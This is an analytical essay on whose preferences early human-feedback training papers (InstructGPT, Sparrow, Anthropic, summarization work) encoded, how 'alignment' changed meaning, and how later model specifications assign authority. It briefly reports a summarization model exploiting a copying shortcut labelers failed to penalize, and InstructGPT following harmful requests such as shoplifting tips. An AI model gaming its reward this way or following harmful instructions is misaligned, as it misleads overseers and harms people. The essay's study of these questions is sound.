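Coyne counts Sparrow as evidence because raters applying a rule, such as the one against financial advice, seem to be detecting something objective. Whether a reply contains financial advice is fairly objective, but Glaese and colleagues had already decided the less objective question of whether an assistant should give any. In his analysis of constitutional AI, in which an AI applies written principles to a model's answers, Coyne treats choosing specific principles as extension and applying them as evidence. Sparrow's raters did by hand roughly what the AI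 does in that method, so their rule judgments seem better described as the same mixture of extension and evidence. When the raters simply picked the response they liked best, they had no rule to apply.

### Which papers does the charge of misattribution fit?

Coyne calls the serious form of misattribution, in which a developer's public account doesn't match its procedure, "responsibility laundering". Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss contraception, and the company explains that independent raters judged such answers harmful. If the company wrote the guideline against those answers and dismissed raters who disagreed, then the company made the decision and is responsible for it.

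Coyne doesn't accuse any of the six teams of this by name. But he says that many procedures with conflicting features will also involve misattribution, and he finds minor conflicts of that kind in the InstructGPT and Anthropic papers.

The 2020 summarization paper and the Sparrow paper were candid about their targets. The summarization researchers said the standard was their own, and the Sparrow researchers listed the people who worked on the rules. Section 5.2 of the InstructGPT preprint was even more candid, since Ouyang and colleagues named themselves and OpenAI there.

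Their abstract also risks making users seem responsible for the model's behavior. If a model follows "user intent", its tips for shoplifters can look like the user's doing, even though the researchers decided to put helpfulness first in training. The researchers correct this impression in the body of the paper, where they call the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its "greatest limitation" and say plainly that they allowed it.

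Similarly, the abstract of the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues suggests that their model learned to copy because labelers took shortcuts. Later in the paper, they take some of the blame themselves, writing, "we failed to detect and penalize this behavior".

Anthropic's paper comes closest to deserving the charge, because its sentence about crowdworkers' common sense leaves out the researchers' own choices, such as how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. But Bai and colleagues reported those choices elsewhere in the paper, so the charge fits the sentence better than the paper as a whole. A company that quoted only that sentence to explain why its assistant refuses a request would misattribute the decision to the crowdworkers.

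A paper can admit to extension without admitting to a fault. Coyne points out that extension keeps responsibility with the developer, so someone remains answerable for harm. He thinks it suits questions of style, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. He prefers authority for politically controversial subjects, and evidence about what a community thinks for questions of offensiveness. By this standard, the researchers' own judgment was a reasonable basis for summaries of Reddit posts, at least where the choice was one of style. It was a weaker basis for InstructGPT, which had to handle style, political controversy and offensiveness with one reward model. Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities, though he acknowledges that somebody must then decide how to weigh those qualities.

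### In the authors' defence

The early papers used "human" mainly in contrast to "programmed". Before 2020, researchers often scored summaries with ROUGE, a program that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE picked the same summary as their labelers in about 57% of comparisons between outputs of their imitation-trained models, and in about 50%, no better than chance, for outputs of their feedback-trained model. Almost any attentive reader would probably have been a better judge, so when the alternative was a program like this, the important fact about the judges was that they were human.

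The same contrast between human preferences and programmed rewards appears in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues hoped to make learning from human preferences as easy as learning from "a programmatic reward signal". Glaese and colleagues likewise begin with tasks for which no program can compute the objective. This contrast is a good defence of the titles, but not of phrases such as "aligned with their users" or "human values", which readers will naturally take as claims about particular people or about humanity.

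The authors could also reply that they were testing a technique. An experiment on whether a model can learn a group's preferences needs some group, and contractors were available. Bai and colleagues said testing a technique was their purpose, and Ouyang and colleagues said much the same. The reply works for claims about the method but is less convincing for InstructGPT, because OpenAI's customers were already using models trained on these preferences.

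The best evidence of candour is how much the authors published. Christiano and colleagues printed their contractors' instructions in full and thanked four of the contractors by name. Ziegler and colleagues also printed their instructions, but warned that these "do not completely define the task" because labelers had also learned from examples. They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers who had trained it, since a good score would not show that the labelers had judged "what we really care about". They included samples so that readers could judge the results. Stiennon and colleagues released more than 64,000 comparisons and thanked 36 contractors by name. However, Bai and colleagues complained in 2022 that other alignment researchers often kept their data private.

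Critics have relied on these disclosures. Hagendorff and Fabi based their objection on agreement rates that OpenAI's researchers had reported, and Buyl and colleagues analysed comparisons that Anthropic had released. Coyne classified the papers largely by quoting their authors' explanations. This reliance biases both the criticism and the four questions against authors who disclose more, because they give readers more chances to find a mismatch. A team that published no guidelines and made only vague claims would have been harder to fault.

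## How did training on feedback come to be called alignment?

The researchers disclosed who their judges were, but the term that spread from their papers, "alignment", does not indicate whose preferences a model has learned. The meaning of "misalignment" changed between 2017 and 2022.

| Project | What was misaligned | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Games and robots, 2017 | The objectives of reinforcement-learning systems | "our values" |
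| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Training a model to imitate human-written text | What "we" care about, meaning good summaries |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Training a model to predict the next word of a web page | Following the user's instructions "helpfully and safely" |

In 2017, "alignment" referred to a general worry about AI. By 2020, Stiennon and colleagues were using it for a fault in a standard training method. Models had usually learned to summarise by imitating summaries that people had written, and the researchers gave three reasons why this worked badly, none of which depends on a conflict of values. Imitation doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also teaches the model to copy bad examples along with good ones. Finally, a model trained only on human text can perform poorly when it has to continue its own.

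Ouyang and colleagues went further in 2022 and called the usual training objective of language models "misaligned", because predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from following instructions. This difference explains why GPT-3 continued a recipe when somebody wanted a shopping list. But an objective can only be misaligned with some purpose, and a novelist who wants a plausible next paragraph may be well served by a model that predicts text. Readers have to guess whose purpose is meant when a writer uses "misaligned" without specifying it.

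The InstructGPT paper also applied the word "alignment" to older work. It described its project as part of a programme "to align AI systems with human intentions" and cited the 2017 paper and the first two summarization papers as earlier parts of that programme. The label may simply have come from the team's name, since a note on the first page places the project within OpenAI's Alignment team.

### What is an alignment tax?

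Once labelers' ratings served as the measure of alignment, a developer could calculate how much computing it took to improve it. Ouyang and colleagues reported that training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.) They concluded that improving the alignment of existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution".

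After reinforcement learning, the model also did worse than GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension, common-sense sentence completion and translation from French. The researchers called this loss of ability an "alignment tax". They worried that if the tax was high, developers would prefer models that were more capable but unaligned.

To reduce the tax, they added a term to the quantity that the model was trained to maximise:

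average of [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of ln π(z)

The first average is over customers' prompts x and the model's answers y, and r is the reward model's score. π is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, and π₀ is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning. A larger β penalizes the model more for differing from that earlier version. The second average is over passages z from GPT-3's original training text, and γ sets their weight.

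The added term is the next-word objective that the researchers called misaligned in their introduction. With some of that training restored, the model beat GPT-3 on the sentence-completion test and recovered part of its losses on the others, while labelers' preferences hardly changed. The criticism and the fix are consistent, because a model can need both kinds of training. But the results show that predicting web text served some purposes that the labelers' ratings did not measure.

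A customer who got worse French translations from InstructGPT than from GPT-3 could reasonably say that the new model was less aligned with what she wanted. The researchers would have counted the worse translations as a drawback of alignment, because they measured alignment by labelers' ratings on prompts, more than 96% of which were in English. Few customers may have noticed, though, since classification and question answering, which public tests favour, made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

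A month later, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used the expression too. They reported severe "alignment taxes" in small models, but found that their larger ones did better on many tests after training, which they called "alignment bonuses".

### Does footnote 10 separate alignment from ordinary product work?

Companies had trained models on human labels for years without calling it alignment. Ouyang and colleagues addressed this in their tenth footnote, attached to a claim that they had tested alignment research on systems with real customers. They wrote that training on human data is common practice, but that its purpose is normally a model that performs well on "a company's specific use case", whereas theirs was to advance the alignment of general-purpose models.

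The procedure doesn't distinguish training on feedback from alignment. Suppose a bank hires forty contractors, writes guidelines for them and has them rank a chatbot's answers to questions about mortgages. If it then trains a reward model on the rankings and uses that model to train the chatbot, it has followed OpenAI's method on a narrower set of prompts.

The range of tasks seems a better dividing line, but still not a clear one. InstructGPT had to write stories, sort text and answer questions, but OpenAI sold a general-purpose model, so handling varied requests was the company's use case. The researchers tested the model on customers' prompts and had labelers mark answers that would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. They also criticised two public collections of language tasks for failing to reflect how people used OpenAI's models. In Section 5.2, directly after the passage with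 the footnote, they described their goal as aligning a model to a specific group "for a specific application", which is close to their description of what other companies do.

The researchers' purpose is a stronger basis for the distinction. They wanted methods that would carry over to future systems, including ones whose work people can't easily judge. A team that only wanted a better product would have had less reason to study whether the model could follow instructions in other languages or explain computer code, both of which were rare in its training data. The footnote therefore fairly describes the research project, but it doesn't help describe the model, which would have given the same answers if the same people had trained it in the same way purely to increase sales.

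### What did later writers keep?

The introduction to the InstructGPT paper limits its claim to "a specific group of people" and rejects any broader notion of "human values". Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) returned to the broader notion in *A Survey of Large Language Models*. In their overview of key techniques, they write that developers need to align language models with "human values", such as being helpful, honest and harmless, and they credit InstructGPT with an effective method "for this purpose". They mention "elaborately designed labeling strategies" there, but don't say whose judgments the labels recorded. Their March 2026 revision kept this wording.

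In late 2022, a writer on an AI-safety forum hailed InstructGPT as a first success in "outer alignment", which means giving a system the right goal. ("Inner alignment" means getting the system to pursue that goal.) The writer said that OpenAI had used feedback to make the model internalise "human preferences". The writer also reproduced OpenAI's own caveats, including the model's bias towards the values of English speakers and OpenAI's doubts about following the average labeler, but called this text "irrelevant".

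If outer alignment means choosing the right goal, then whose preferences define that goal is part of the problem. The writer had a partial excuse for treating the question as irrelevant, because the successes celebrated in the post were greater truthfulness and fewer invented facts, which almost any group of labelers would have wanted.

Other authors kept the restriction. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, praised the InstructGPT researchers for saying how labelers, researchers and OpenAI had shaped the preferences in the model. Coyne treated the labelers as extensions of the researchers, and Santurkar and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with what the company had disclosed about its labelers.

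Three of these five texts mention the particular people whose preferences were targeted, one quotes the restriction to those people but dismisses it, and one replaces it with "human values". Five texts are too few to measure how common each habit is. The three that mention these people are all about whose views models reflect, so their authors had more reason to read Section 5.2 than a writer who needs one sentence on how chatbots are trained.

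The broad wording has since reached other fields. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the legal scholar Caputo (2026) defines alignment as getting AI models "to conform to human values" and describes feedback training as aligning models to "human preferences". He still asks "whose values?" when a rule has several possible readings, because he compares AI models to judges.

### Is "alignment" an empty word?

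Kirk and colleagues discussed the vagueness of "alignment" using the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an empty signifier, a word with no fixed meaning that very different groups can support because each gives it its own meaning. Laclau thought this vagueness helps keep dominant groups in power. As evidence that writers on AI shared no definition, Kirk and colleagues listed some of the things those writers wanted systems aligned with, including standards, motives, goals, expectations and norms of communication.

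The word can stay vague, they argued, only until somebody collects data. A developer then has to write a question for labelers to answer, and deciding *which* values matter becomes a matter of *whose*. They proposed that developers report two choices. One is whether labelers judge general quality or named qualities. The other is whether guidelines fix a single meaning or labelers apply their own. They placed several of the early projects, and one later dataset, as follows:

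| | Guidelines fix the meaning | Labelers or voters apply their own |
|---|---|---|
| General quality ("better", "good") | OpenAI's GPT-2 work and both later summarization projects | A dataset of votes on Reddit |
| Named qualities | WebGPT | Anthropic's assistant |

Kirk and colleagues did not recommend any of the four approaches, but they warned that loose instructions can hide influence as well as share it. Letting labelers decide for themselves may look democratic even when the labelers are a few people in the United States, whose local views can then pass for universal ones. They pointed out that Anthropic invited personal interpretation from the labelers of its dataset but made no provision for recording who those labelers were.

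The warning is sound, but "empty" is too strong for the original papers. In each of them, the researchers used "alignment" in a definite sense, such as scoring well with a particular team of labelers. The word lost that meaning as other people repeated it without the details. A long list of definitions is also evidence that a word has too many meanings rather than none. Kirk and colleagues mention Laclau's related idea of a *floating* signifier, whose meaning shifts with context, and it seems to fit their evidence better. To show that "alignment" is empty in Laclau's political sense, they would need evidence that its vagueness helps keep someone in power, but they offer only an analogy.

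One defence of the word is that every field needs a general name, and doctors work together despite disagreeing about what health is. This is a good defence of "alignment research" as the name of a field, but a weaker one of "aligned" as a description of a product. A company that calls its chatbot aligned should be able to say in what respect, as should a food company that calls its cereal healthy. Kirk and colleagues also concede that people mostly agree about extreme cases. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot that tries to hurt people, so even a vague claim of alignment rules something out.

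OpenAI later made a related argument about its own rules in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It wrote that being "helpful and safe" depends on value judgments that intelligence alone can't settle. If being "helpful and safe" were the only rule, the model would decide what to refuse, and people would have no way to debate what it should refuse.

### Did the papers cause the shift?

Ouyang and colleagues noted in Section 5.2 that the literature often used the phrase "human values", so the habit must predate their paper. In two 2021 examples that Kirk and colleagues collected, Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant "aligned with human values", and a group that included several DeepMind researchers wanted agents aligned with "what humans want". An earlier definition, from Leike and colleagues in 2018, was about acting on the user's intentions and did not include labelers.

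The InstructGPT abstract probably contributed to the broad wording, because it omits the restriction to a specific group. But the paper's introduction states that restriction, to labelers and researchers, one paragraph after the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless", which Zhao and colleagues repeat. Readers who took the three words from that page could have seen the restriction there too.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought many new authors and readers to the field. Zhao and colleagues found that the average number of preprints with "large language model" in the title or abstract rose from 0.40 a day to 8.58 after the release. Many of the new authors had presumably not followed the earlier debates. They needed a short description of what feedback training does, and a broad one was already in use.

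That explanation is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, since it measures how many papers mentioned language models rather than how they described alignment. A better test would compare citations of InstructGPT from the nine months before ChatGPT with later ones. If authors were already dropping the restriction in the summer of 2022, ChatGPT only made an existing habit more common. The forum post is one small sign that they were, since it probably appeared a few weeks before ChatGPT.

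This evidence suggests that the wording came mostly from older usage and spread mostly because of ChatGPT. The InstructGPT researchers are less responsible, but they did leave the restriction out of the part of the paper that most people read.

### Who has the final word now?

Eleven weeks after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) in response to users who had shared answers they found politically biased or offensive. The company promised to let users customise ChatGPT more and to seek more public input into its decisions. Users could adapt the model "up to limits defined by society", but there was no procedure for society to define them. Labelers, whom OpenAI now called reviewers, worked from company guidelines that Kirk and colleagues describe as precise and detailed, and in practice OpenAI made the final decisions.

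A blogger objected in *Response to OpenAI's How AI systems should behave, who gets to decide* (2023) that OpenAI had offered the public "influence" but not "ownership". The blogger compared influence to voting for a feature on a company's website, while owners decide what gets built and profit from it. This describes the offer accurately, but a company can also take a middle option by keeping ownership and agreeing to be bound by a public decision, as with Coyne's "mini-legislature".

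Developers have since tried several ways of consulting the public:

- In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic methods of setting rules for AI.
- In the same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the result.
- For an earlier version of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI ran a pilot study with more than 1,000 users, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*.
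- In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, compared their views with the Model Spec, and changed some passages where they disagreed with it.

Unlike any labeler in the papers of 2017 to 2022, the Americans in Anthropic's experiment helped write the rules instead of applying them. But researchers edited their statements into the final list, and Anthropic had not promised to use it. The company later added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution it used to train Claude 3. OpenAI has likewise said that "diverse perspectives reflecting the public interest" should shape how AI systems behave. In all these experiments, the company decided what to do with the public's advice.

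OpenAI explained in March 2026 how it revises the Model Spec. Any employee can comment or propose changes, and dozens have written parts of the text. A group drawn from research, product, legal and other departments approves the final version. Public feedback has led to many changes, but the public has no vote.

The Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's firm rules come first, then instructions from developers, who build products on the model, and then instructions from users. Most other rules are defaults that developers and users can change. For instance, a user can normally override the default against abuse by asking the model to make fun of them, but a firm rule forbids helping anyone make a bomb. OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue independently, and that if it trained models to obey only the instructions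 it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

This argument has some merit, since wide defaults do leave many moral choices to users. But OpenAI decides where the defaults end and the firm rules begin, and that decision also involves moral choices.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists "faithfulness to human intent" first and calls it the foundation of the approach. The phrase resembles the end of the InstructGPT abstract, but this time OpenAI also set out who can overrule whom. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Constantin's *OpenAI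 rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck.

On ordinary requests, the new text also leaves the final decision to the user, even if the model predicts that they would want something else on reflection. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. If a user is about to send an angry email that they may regret, the model can point this out, but it should not treat its prediction of their regret as their decision. In Gabriel's terms, the model may help people work out their ideal preferences but may not act on its own guess about them.

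Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI had dropped instructions for the model to love humanity and be curious, as part of retiring guidance on style. He thought this was a mistake, because loving humanity is not a matter of style. Whether or not he is right, OpenAI had the authority to remove the passages, and he could only object afterwards.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles of action. In the version published in January 2026, Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, businesses that build on Claude, and users, and generally trusts them in that order. Claude may refuse to help with something it finds clearly wrong, even if Anthropic asks. But it must not resist correction or shutdown, and if these parties disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes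 decide. Anthropic bases this on its legal and practical responsibility for Claude and does not claim to be especially wise.

Labelers, who came first in Section 5.2 of the InstructGPT paper, have no rank in either company's order of authority. They may still be involved in the training. When OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024, it said it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and labelers, the role Coyne calls extension.

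The current documents are much clearer than the early papers about who is in charge, but they contain less about how the training works. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and tries to keep the details of training out of it. The Model Spec explains which rules a user may override, but a reader would need an appendix like the one Ouyang and colleagues published in 2022 to find out how a developer screened its labelers, how often the labelers agreed and who wrote the prompts.
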